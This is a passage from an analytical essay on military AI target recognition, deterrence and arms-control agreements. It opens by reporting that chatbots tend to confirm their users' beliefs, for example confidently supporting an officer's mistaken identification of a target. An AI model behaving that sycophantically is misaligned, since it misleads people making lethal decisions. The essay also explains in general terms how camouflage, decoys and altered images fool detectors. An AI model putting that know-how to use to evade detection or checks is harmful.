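Language models may create the opposite problem. Pentagon advisers have pointed Manson to research showing that chatbots tend to agree with their users. An officer who believes a building is a barracks and asks a chatbot to confirm it may receive a confident summary of everything that supports that view. An official told Manson that suitable instructions to the model can limit such errors. That claim would be fairly easy to test by asking the model the same question in different ways.

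### Could recognition software save lives?

The argument for recognition software is that tired people miss things. During one American operation, an algorithm quickly detected a farmer walking across a field that US forces were about to attack, and they called off the strike. Manson says the human viewers took about 40 seconds to notice the farmer. At other times, algorithms picked out US Marines on a battlefield quickly enough for commanders to confirm that the Marines were safe before firing a missile at the enemy.

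Supporters also point to an American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. US forces did not use Maven in the strike. According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video.

This may be partly true. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike for the Air Force, found that the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, though the child was hard to see for anyone not looking. A good detector might have found the child in time. But the crew's more basic mistake was believing, after watching an aid worker's car for hours, that he was a terrorist preparing an attack. Software that correctly labelled the man, his car and the containers he was loading would not have corrected that belief, and might have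 seemed to confirm it.

A Maven team member who witnessed a friendly fire incident in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" and that the machine "can't be worse than a human". The second claim is too strong. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery's software classified a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border as an enemy missile. The battery shot it down, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the Patriot's operators had about a minute to decide. The Patriot used programmed rules rather than a trained network, but a modern detector can also misidentify targets with high confidence, and hurried operators may accept its mistakes.

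Minab is a better example of what AI might do for civilians. The military had months, perhaps years, in which software could have compared new satellite images of each listed building with old ones and flagged any new fences, entrances or playgrounds. Speed would have been a clear advantage, since a false alert would only have taken up some of an analyst's time. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them". Such software would still help only if commanders acted on its warnings, and they reportedly failed to act on warnings before the Minab strike.

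Software that makes each strike safer can still lead to more civilian deaths. If it halves the average number of civilians killed per strike but the military strikes ten times as many targets, five times as many civilians die. Supporters could reply that a faster campaign ends the war sooner or replaces less precise bombing. There is little evidence for this from the Iran war so far, because fighting was still going on nearly nine months later, but one war is not enough to establish what would have happened at a slower pace.

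To test the claim, the military could replay old drone footage, including the Kabul video, to analysts with and without the software, and count how many civilians each group noticed. It could also compare units that received Maven earlier with similar units that received it later. For real strikes, researchers would need the software's original detections, the time each reviewer spent, the targets that reviewers rejected, and an independent finding of who was killed. They would have to include strikes that went well, because they cannot tell from disasters alone how often the software prevented one.

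Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. After Minab, the military completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week. By early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. But Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

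## How do rivals react when they become easier to find?

A military whose launchers have become easier to find can hide them better, build more of them or prepare to fire them sooner. Better hiding mostly makes the rival's new software less effective. Building more launchers or preparing to fire sooner can contribute to an arms race and, when the missiles are nuclear, make a crisis more dangerous.

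### The hunt for Iran's launchers

Iran kept many of its launchers in tunnels and spread others around the countryside, in barns and thickets and under bridges, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026). Iran's air defences had largely failed, so Israeli and American drones could wait overhead.

Missile crews were safest when they were inactive. They could set up and fire in as little as ten minutes at a prepared site, but an improvised one, such as a roadside, could add up to 30 minutes. Once they fired, satellites detected the missile's heat and passed on the launch position. Lorries delivering new missiles also revealed hiding places.

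Three reports, The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses* and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), give very different impressions of the result:

| Date (2026) | Estimate | Who made it |
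|---|---|---|
| Early March | 60% of launchers destroyed | Israel |
| 12 March | About two-thirds destroyed | Israel |
| End of the 40-day air campaign | About 330 of 470 (70%) destroyed or disabled | Israel |
| Early May | About 70% still in service | US intelligence |

The last two rows conflict less than they seem to. About 100 of the launchers on Israel's list were intact but stuck behind bombed tunnel entrances, and Iran began digging them out. Recovering them would give Iran about 240 of the 470, or 51%. Israel also counted mainly long-range launchers that could reach its territory, while the American estimate covered all of Iran. US commanders had chosen to seal many entrances to save bunker-busting bombs for possible wars in Asia.

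The returns fell quickly. Israel's total barely rose in the second week, when Iran seems to have been adapting. None of these figures shows how many launchers recognition software found.

Hiding also limited how much Iran could fire, though. Iran fired as many as 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day and only seven on a day later that week. Some of the launchers that stopped firing had been destroyed, but others may have been hiding. In a conventional war, a launcher that never comes out is almost as harmless as a destroyed one. Hiding is much less of a drawback for a nuclear launcher, which has to survive and fire only once.

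### Paint, dummies and false signals

Each kind of sensor has its own countermeasures. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, list camouflage and decoys against cameras, jammers and radar-absorbing materials against radar, and short bursts of transmission or buried cables against radio interception.

A military can also make real launchers look ordinary instead of building fake ones. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a nuclear missile that would travel in what looked like a common lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads.

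Launchers are so rare that a detector that mistakes only one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, according to Fetter and Sankaran. Their figure implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. That ratio is reasonable for a search of a whole country, but far too high if the attacker already knows which few roads the launchers use.

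In Ukraine, Russian troops have painted vehicles in bold stripes like those on First World War warships. According to Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, the stripes may confuse Ukrainian drones, but AI experts say no vivid pattern will work for long. Developers can photograph the striped lorries and retrain the detector, which may then find them more easily than plain ones. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins placed in trenches. Photographs of striped lorries or mannequins don't show how many drones were fooled.

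Armies can also deceive enemies who intercept their radio signals. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Édouard Maurin (2026) recounts that his first mission at a command post in Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call for the Russians who were listening in. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming one of the primary tasks of uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations.

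Stories about successful decoys also need checking. During the Iran war, pictures spread online that seemed to show American and Israeli bombs wasted on aircraft painted on the ground. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* traced the pictures to an AI image generator.

### Why an altered picture can fool a classifier

A vision model combines small contributions from thousands of pixels into a score for each label. Suppose somebody changes 10,000 pixels very slightly, each in the direction that lowers the score for "launcher". If each change lowers the score by 0.001, together they lower it by 10, which might be enough to make "bus" the top label. A person may not notice the difference, because no single pixel has changed much.

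A rival that alters pictures to fool a model may not need a copy of it. Fetter and Sankaran report that pictures made to fool one network often fool networks trained by other teams, so a military could practise on a substitute. Defences exist, but in 2020 researchers broke 13 of them, though they found no single attack that works against every defence.

Fooling a drone with a disguised launcher is harder than fooling a program with an edited file. The launcher's crew can change only its surface, and the drone then views it through dust, in changing light and from angles the crew can't choose. Researchers have succeeded with physical alterations in some tests, for instance by altering stop signs to confuse self-driving cars.

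Extra sensors help an attacker detect decoys because paint that confuses a camera does little to change a radar echo or hide a hot engine. If a decoy fools a camera 60% of the time, an infrared sensor 40% and a radar 25%, and these chances are independent, it fools all three only 6% of the time. But if the attacker strikes only when all three sensors agree, the crew of a real launcher needs to fool just one, so knowing about this rule would help them.

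Detectors can also fail without any deception. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile from a slanting angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from nearly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence score was 90%. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they came down, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers had to make eleven software changes before the system worked against these missiles.

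Those engineers had time to learn from failure, but an attacker trying to destroy a nuclear force would have to succeed on the first attempt, against tricks the other side may never have used in peacetime.

### Could an attacker find every nuclear launcher?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker would need to locate the other side's submarines and mobile launchers, as well as its fixed missiles, to remove that capability in a first strike.

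If a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, an average of five will survive. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of destroying all 50. To raise that to 50%, the attacker would need a 98.6% chance of destroying each launcher.

The launchers' fates may not be independent. Five launchers in one garrison could all be lost to the same strike, and a network that learns to see through one disguise can probably see through every copy of it. In the table, the attacker has a 90% chance against each separate launcher, each base or the shared disguise:

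| Arrangement of the 50 launchers | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Each hides separately | 5 | 0.5% |
| Ten bases with five launchers each | 5 | 35% |
| Five bases with ten launchers each | 5 | 59% |
| All rely on one disguise | 5 | 90% |

In the last case the attacker also has a 10% chance of destroying nothing and facing all 50. Only a reckless leader would accept that risk, but the defender can't assume the attacker's leader is careful.

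A single weakness can expose many weapons at once. Iran's tunnels protected its launchers from most bombs, but one blocked entrance could trap several of them. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in cargo trucks and hit 40 aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers standing in the open, according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*. That operation took 18 months to plan and relied more on spies and known airfields than on software that can find hidden targets.

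CSIS also modelled an American nuclear strike on China. Mobile missiles still in their peacetime garrisons were very vulnerable. Even with the force dispersed on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers survived, with fewer than 30 working warheads. These results depend heavily on detection rates taken from a 2020 study, and nobody can test those rates without a war. CSIS warns the United States against trying to exploit this advantage, partly because it would also need to keep enough warheads to deter Russia.

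An attacker that finds a mobile launcher can still miss it. A long-range missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a launcher driving at 40 km/h can move 20 kilometres in half an hour. American nuclear missiles can't receive a new position in flight. According to Fetter and Sankaran, an attacker would therefore need up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and several dozen if it could leave the road. Attacking 50 launchers with 30 warheads each would take 1,500 warheads.

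Submarines are even harder to find. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a very good magnetic sensor that can detect a submarine five kilometres away. Searching the patrol area once a day would take about 10,000 drones carrying that sensor, all in constant flight, which is roughly as many as there are airliners in the air at any moment. The PLA has made many requests for submarine-detection software, but software doesn't reduce the area that has to be searched.

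Such sensors would be more useful in a narrow strait. Noisy submarines are also easier to follow from port, and China's are much noisier than American or Russian ones, so better detection probably threatens China's deterrent more than America's.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible now but argues that AI could make one possible. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites a similar view from Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who think AI and robots could track an arsenal in real time. This is at least plausible for launchers on land, particularly those of a small force with few bases. Tracking submarines in the open ocean would take far more than better recognition, because software can't classify a signal that no sensor has picked up.

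### When fear of a search is enough

A government can't inspect its rival's detectors, so it may react to a capability that doesn't exist. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat detection even by a superintelligent AI. They reply that unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". Two of them had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that nuclear powers that expect to lose their weapons will take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Both papers are mainly about AI far more powerful than today's target detectors.

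Leaders already have little time to respond to a missile attack. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a ballistic missile attack on one route from Russia would leave the American president about 14 minutes to decide after radar had confirmed it. Even with missile flight times unchanged, recognition software can shorten the time leaders have before any launch, by persuading them that their own missiles may soon be destroyed. Kempkey and colleagues point out that leaders in Cold War crises often had hours to decide. Trevithick reported that Senator Rounds, in his warning about Chinese targeting networks, said AI was bringing closer the point where war could start "a lot more quickly".

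The opposite argument is that leaders also panic when they know too little. In 1983 the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) attributes this partly to biased Soviet readings of the evidence. Clear, frequent pictures of quiet NATO bases might have calmed Soviet leaders. Fetter and Sankaran likewise expect better satellites to make surprise attacks less likely and to make countries assume the worst less often.

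Both arguments are sound, but they concern different information. It is reassuring to learn that a rival's launchers are still in their garages, while learning which road each one is on makes an attack possible. The same satellites and software can supply both kinds of information. Even the first kind can be dangerous, because a leader who sees launchers getting ready to leave may decide that this is the last chance to hit them. Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launches don't solve this, since a frightened person can also fire too soon.

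War games in which language models play national leaders are evidence about how those models make decisions, but not about whether recognition software can find a submarine.

### Which reactions feed the arms race?

Suppose better software raises a rival's chance of destroying each of a country's 50 launchers from 90% to 95%. The average number of survivors falls from 5 to 2.5. The country can get back to 5 by building 50 more launchers, or by hiding the existing ones well enough to bring the rate back down to 90%. The rival would then have a reason to buy more missiles to cover the extra launchers, or to retrain its software to find the better-hidden ones.

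| Reaction | What it does to the search | Likely response from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage, decoys, radio silence | Causes more misses and false alerts | New training images, more kinds of sensor |
| More launchers | Adds targets | More missiles and sensors |
| Faster alert | Lets missiles leave before the strike arrives | Faster alert on its own side |
| Weapons against satellites | Blinds some sensors | Spare satellites, similar weapons |

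Hiding can start its own competition, but mostly in paint, software and sensors. It can still do harm, because a launcher disguised as a civilian lorry puts real lorries at risk.

China is the most important possible example of a country building more weapons because its forces are easier to find. CSIS counts 350 new missile silos due by the 2030s and thinks China is building them for several reasons, including to have a force that can survive an attack. Silos are an odd response to better detection, since private researchers found China's in commercial satellite images. In the CSIS model, only two or three of the missiles in them would survive a first strike. The silo missiles would add much more to deterrence if China launched them on warning of an attack, but it has only three early-warning satellites, so the warning might be wrong.

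China's silos are hard to attribute to recognition software. Chinese strategists also worry about American cyberattacks, accurate conventional missiles and missile defences, and American nuclear weapons could hit fixed silos without any AI. The United States faces a similar problem with its non-nuclear launchers. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, says it is uncertain whether the mobile launchers of new Army and Marine units there could survive against the PLA.

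If a rival builds more launchers, they eventually show up in satellite pictures and budgets. Putting existing forces on faster alert may add no weapons and cost little, so a test of arms races based on military spending, like Wallace's, could miss it.

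## Could agreements slow the competition?

An agreement could make some uses of recognition software less dangerous, but would probably not stop any of the four countries from building it. No treaty specifically limits the software today. The main negotiations, in Geneva, concern autonomous weapons, so they leave out systems like Maven, in which software finds the target and a person approves the strike.

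### Why is the software so hard to limit?

Arms control has worked best for things that inspectors can count. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and let each side count the other's silos, submarines and bombers. AI is hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

Most of a military detector is civilian technology. A network that finds launchers in drone video can be built from the same free model as one that counts cattle, and both can run on the same small computer. A treaty that banned the model would also ban its civilian uses. The military part is mainly the labelled pictures, and a hundred thousand of them fit on a pocket-sized disk.

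A software update can also remove an agreed limit overnight. Two countries might agree that a drone may mark a target but must wait for its operator's approval before attacking. The check for that approval may be only a few lines of code. Engineers could delete them after an inspection, send the new version to thousands of drones, and restore the old one before the inspectors came back.

Inspectors looking at a drone from outside would see the same camera, antenna and computer however it chooses its targets. Ukrainian experts worked out how the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia chose theirs by reading the software, but finding the same Nvidia module in a Geran-2 did not show how that drone worked. Inspectors could learn more by reading the code and testing the detector, but they would also learn which targets it misses, which few militaries would reveal to a rival.

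In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial answer in which investigators would check the records of attacks instead of the weapons. After each attack, the military would store the video and the operator's commands, and publish a short digital fingerprint computed from the file. Changing the file later would change the fingerprint, so investigators could tell whether anybody had altered it. This would catch a military that doctored its records after a disaster, but not one that faked them from the start.

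### The Biological Weapons Convention

The best-known agreement with weak verification is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans making and keeping biological weapons but did not set up inspections. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly built an enormous programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

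Weak verification let the Soviet Union hide a very large violation of the Biological Weapons Convention behind civilian work. Hiding a violation would be even easier with software. Weak verification also left the United States unable to prove that it had stopped its own program, and some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 2001 Washington rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats. Any government could make the same argument against letting foreigners test its detectors.

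Still, the Biological Weapons Convention did some good. Nearly every country has joined it, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. But these weapons were fairly easy to give up because most armed forces didn't want them much. All four countries want recognition software badly, so a ban on having it would probably work less well than the convention did. Rules against particular uses are more likely to work, especially if most generals would avoid those uses anyway.

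### Rules for uses, tests and accidents

The clearest limit on one use of military AI is a promise that a person will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Such a promise is easy to make, because hardly any leader wants to hand that decision to a machine and militaries can still use the same software for other purposes. But outsiders cannot verify that a country is keeping it.

Countries could also agree on shared test standards, including how to measure recall and precision and a requirement to test each detector in the terrain and weather where they plan to use it. They would probably have to keep the results secret, because a country that admitted its software found only 20% of launchers in snow would be telling its enemies when to move their launchers. Even so, a common method would give cautious officers in each country a standard to cite when their superiors were in a hurry.

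Incident reporting would mean telling other governments when a system had failed dangerously. This seems hard to achieve when US Central Command has had the initial report on the Minab school strike since April and has not published it. It might be more realistic for countries to report only failures that a rival could mistake for an attack.

A crisis hotline is also meant to keep an accident from being taken for a deliberate attack. If an American drone boat's detector mistook a Chinese coastguard ship for a warship and the boat attacked it, American officials could call within minutes to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The Chinese officer who took the call might not believe them, or China might not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

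### The 2023 declaration and the summits

The United States led the first broad attempt at common rules, releasing the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) lists Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea among the countries that joined. China and Russia did not join.

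The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it applies to Maven. Its signatories agreed that their defence personnel should be able to audit how developers built a system and what data they used. They also agreed to test systems for their intended uses and to train operators to avoid automation bias. But the declaration isn't binding, and nobody checks whether the signatories comply. Two years after writing it, the United States cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by half.

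A separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in the Netherlands the same month. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore research institute, follows how support for the summits' documents has changed:

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
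| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No | Yes |

Russia has endorsed none of them. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit signed the declaration on the day. Others joined later, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now includes Ukraine.

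The American refusal fits the Trump administration's wider complaint that too many international efforts promote "burdensome" regulation. Delegates quoted in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) said that friction between the United States and its European allies also made some other countries hesitate.

The REAIM (2026) text is the most relevant of these documents to target recognition. Its signatories agree in the twelfth paragraph that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". They also agree that how much a person does should depend partly on that person's training and fatigue, which are sensible factors to consider when an officer has 86 seconds per target. The text also covers test requirements, records that investigators can follow, incident reporting and crisis communication.

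Most of this is loosely worded. For example, countries should share information "where consistent with national security" and "consider" arrangements for a crisis. An independent commission had advised REAIM to seek a binding agreement on human control of nuclear launches and a permanent forum for talks. RSIS points out that the summit adopted neither recommendation.

### Who decides on a nuclear launch?

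All four countries have promised to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons, but in different words. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out their statements:

| Country | Most recent promise listed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | A person "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
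| Russia | 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" |
| China | November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons |
| Britain | 2024 | Human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |

The American and British promises are the broadest because they include the work of informing the leader who decides. The Russian promise is harder to interpret. The Soviet Union built a system called "Dead Hand" to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating a launch, and think automation might appeal to a weaker state that is falling behind.

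In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed, for the first time, that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't restrict software that finds a rival's launchers or warns of an attack. Suppose a detector mistakes lorries leaving a Chinese base for missile launchers getting ready to fire, and an American president orders a nuclear strike because of it. The strike would still be consistent with the statement, because a person made the decision.

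Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, therefore calls the principle necessary but insufficient. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes automatic "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block any action by AI that led towards nuclear use. He also wants independent audits and regular reports on how each military uses AI in nuclear operations. A country could remove firebreaks with an update, as it could other limits on software. But it would have a reason to keep them, because they would protect it from its own mistakes.

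The nuclear powers seem more willing to make these promises separately than to accept a common rule. According to RSIS, all of them either voted against a 2025 UN resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons or abstained. The Arms Control Association says that, as of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed since

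Talks between the United States and China then picked up. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could help with accidents involving recognition software if the two sides count these as AI-related incidents.

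Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him saying at one point that the agreement covers "any military decisions" and at another that it covers only "major" military actions.

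The difference matters a great deal for target recognition. If the agreement covers every decision, a person would have to take part each time software selected a launcher for attack. If it covers only major operations, a president could order an air campaign and let software choose the thousand targets. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). US officials say people approved every target, so even an agreement covering every decision would have allowed the strike on the school in Minab.

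At the same gathering, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Open Magazine's *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’* (2026). Britain is not part of those talks, and it is unclear whether they will cover AI.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In November 2026, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries asked for negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons and wanted to finish them within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

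At UN talks on "killer robots", about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to an AFP report in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The members agreed to draft a text by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners told the Associated Press that it only put off the problem for two more years (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Both descriptions seem fair, since the members had discussed these weapons for 13 years without agreeing to draft anything.

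Russia was the main obstacle to an agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that it blocked formal negotiations. Russia says human control is an important limit on weapons that use AI, but it objects to including terms such as "meaningful human control" in agreements because international law doesn't define them. The legal objection is reasonable, but it also suits Russia's interests, since Russia has been testing drones that choose their own targets.

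China has long sounded more open to a ban than the United States or Russia, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, Chinese diplomats described their concern as weapons that nobody could stop after launch and that could teach themselves to do more than people expected. A drone that uses a detector that does not keep learning to find and attack a launcher would not meet that description, so China could accept such a ban and keep the drone.

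Britain argued in earlier rounds of talks that the existing laws of war were enough. Its policy requires some human involvement in choosing targets, but ministers have been reconsidering how much it should require.

Any rules the members agree on will probably not cover decision-support systems. They could also encourage superficial checking, because a military that wanted to avoid the rules could have an officer press "accept" every few seconds and say that its weapon wasn't autonomous.

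### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal, the Manchester Compact, has a different purpose, and Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on it while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and the public benefits. Burnham is most worried about AI that improves itself without human direction.

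The announcement does not mention military use. The Maven Smart System has used a commercial language model, and outside experts might find faults in such a model before the Pentagon does. The compact could therefore affect targeting indirectly, though it would not affect the detectors.

The table compares what the main efforts cover:

| Effort | Which of the four take part | Target recognition with a human decision | Autonomous weapons | Binding |
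|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | United States, Britain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | No | Nuclear launch decisions only | No |
| REAIM text, 2026 | Britain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trump–Xi agreement, November 2026 | United States, China | Unclear | Yes, perhaps only for major actions | Apparently not |
| Geneva talks, to 2028 | All four | No | Yes | Undecided |
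| Manchester Compact, proposed | Britain | No | No | Undecided |

### Would a careful country lose by signing?

The case against signing an agreement is strongest when it requires a person to approve each target just before the attack. That approval depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. If jamming cuts off six drones in ten before their operators can approve the targets, a country that follows the rule loses those six attacks, while a rival that has secretly removed the rule from its software can still carry out all ten.

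The risk of getting caught isn't equal either. American and British auditors, journalists and legislators would have a fair chance of exposing a violation by their own side, while Chinese and Russian officials could hide one much more easily. So the careful country would give up something useful in exchange for a promise it couldn't check. The United States accepted such a promise from the Soviet Union in 1972, but what it gave up then wasn't useful.

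I find no good answer to this for drones under heavy jamming.

This objection is much weaker against the other measures. Jamming does not stop a country from testing a detector before a war or answering a hotline. A country that already has strict rules, as Britain does, also gives up little by signing an agreement that repeats them.

### What would each country gain from limits?

The best argument for limits is that a country can benefit from them even if it doesn't fully trust its rival. In the deployment game, the rival's choice matters when untested detectors fail fairly often.

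Let *q* be the chance that the rival tests. In that case, testing gains the country 0.2 points if the rival tests too and costs it 0.1 if the rival doesn't, so it is the better choice when:

0.2*q* > 0.1(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/3

An agreement on test standards would therefore make testing the better choice if it raised the country's estimate of the chance that its rival will test from 20% to 40%, even though the country would still think the rival probably won't. Visits, shared methods and the occasional honest report of a failure might raise the estimate that much without any inspection of code. The payoffs are invented, though, and trust makes no difference if untested detectors usually work.

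Each country also has its own reasons to want an agreement. The United States has the most to lose from an accident that starts a war it was otherwise deterring, and its lead in headquarters software gives it more time for testing than the others have. China's leaders want firm control over their armed forces, and the country's noisy submarines and land-based missiles would be safer if both sides limited how they used tracking software. Britain can't outspend the others, and all its nuclear weapons are on submarines, so it would gain from rules that made a surprise attack on submarines less likely.

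Russia has the least reason to limit its drones, since it suffers so little of the harm when one fails. It has more reason to worry about software that could help an enemy find its mobile nuclear missiles. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that countries may find it easier to cooperate on AI and nuclear weapons together than on either alone. If so, Russia is more likely to accept limits in the nuclear talks that the three presidents have promised than in Geneva.
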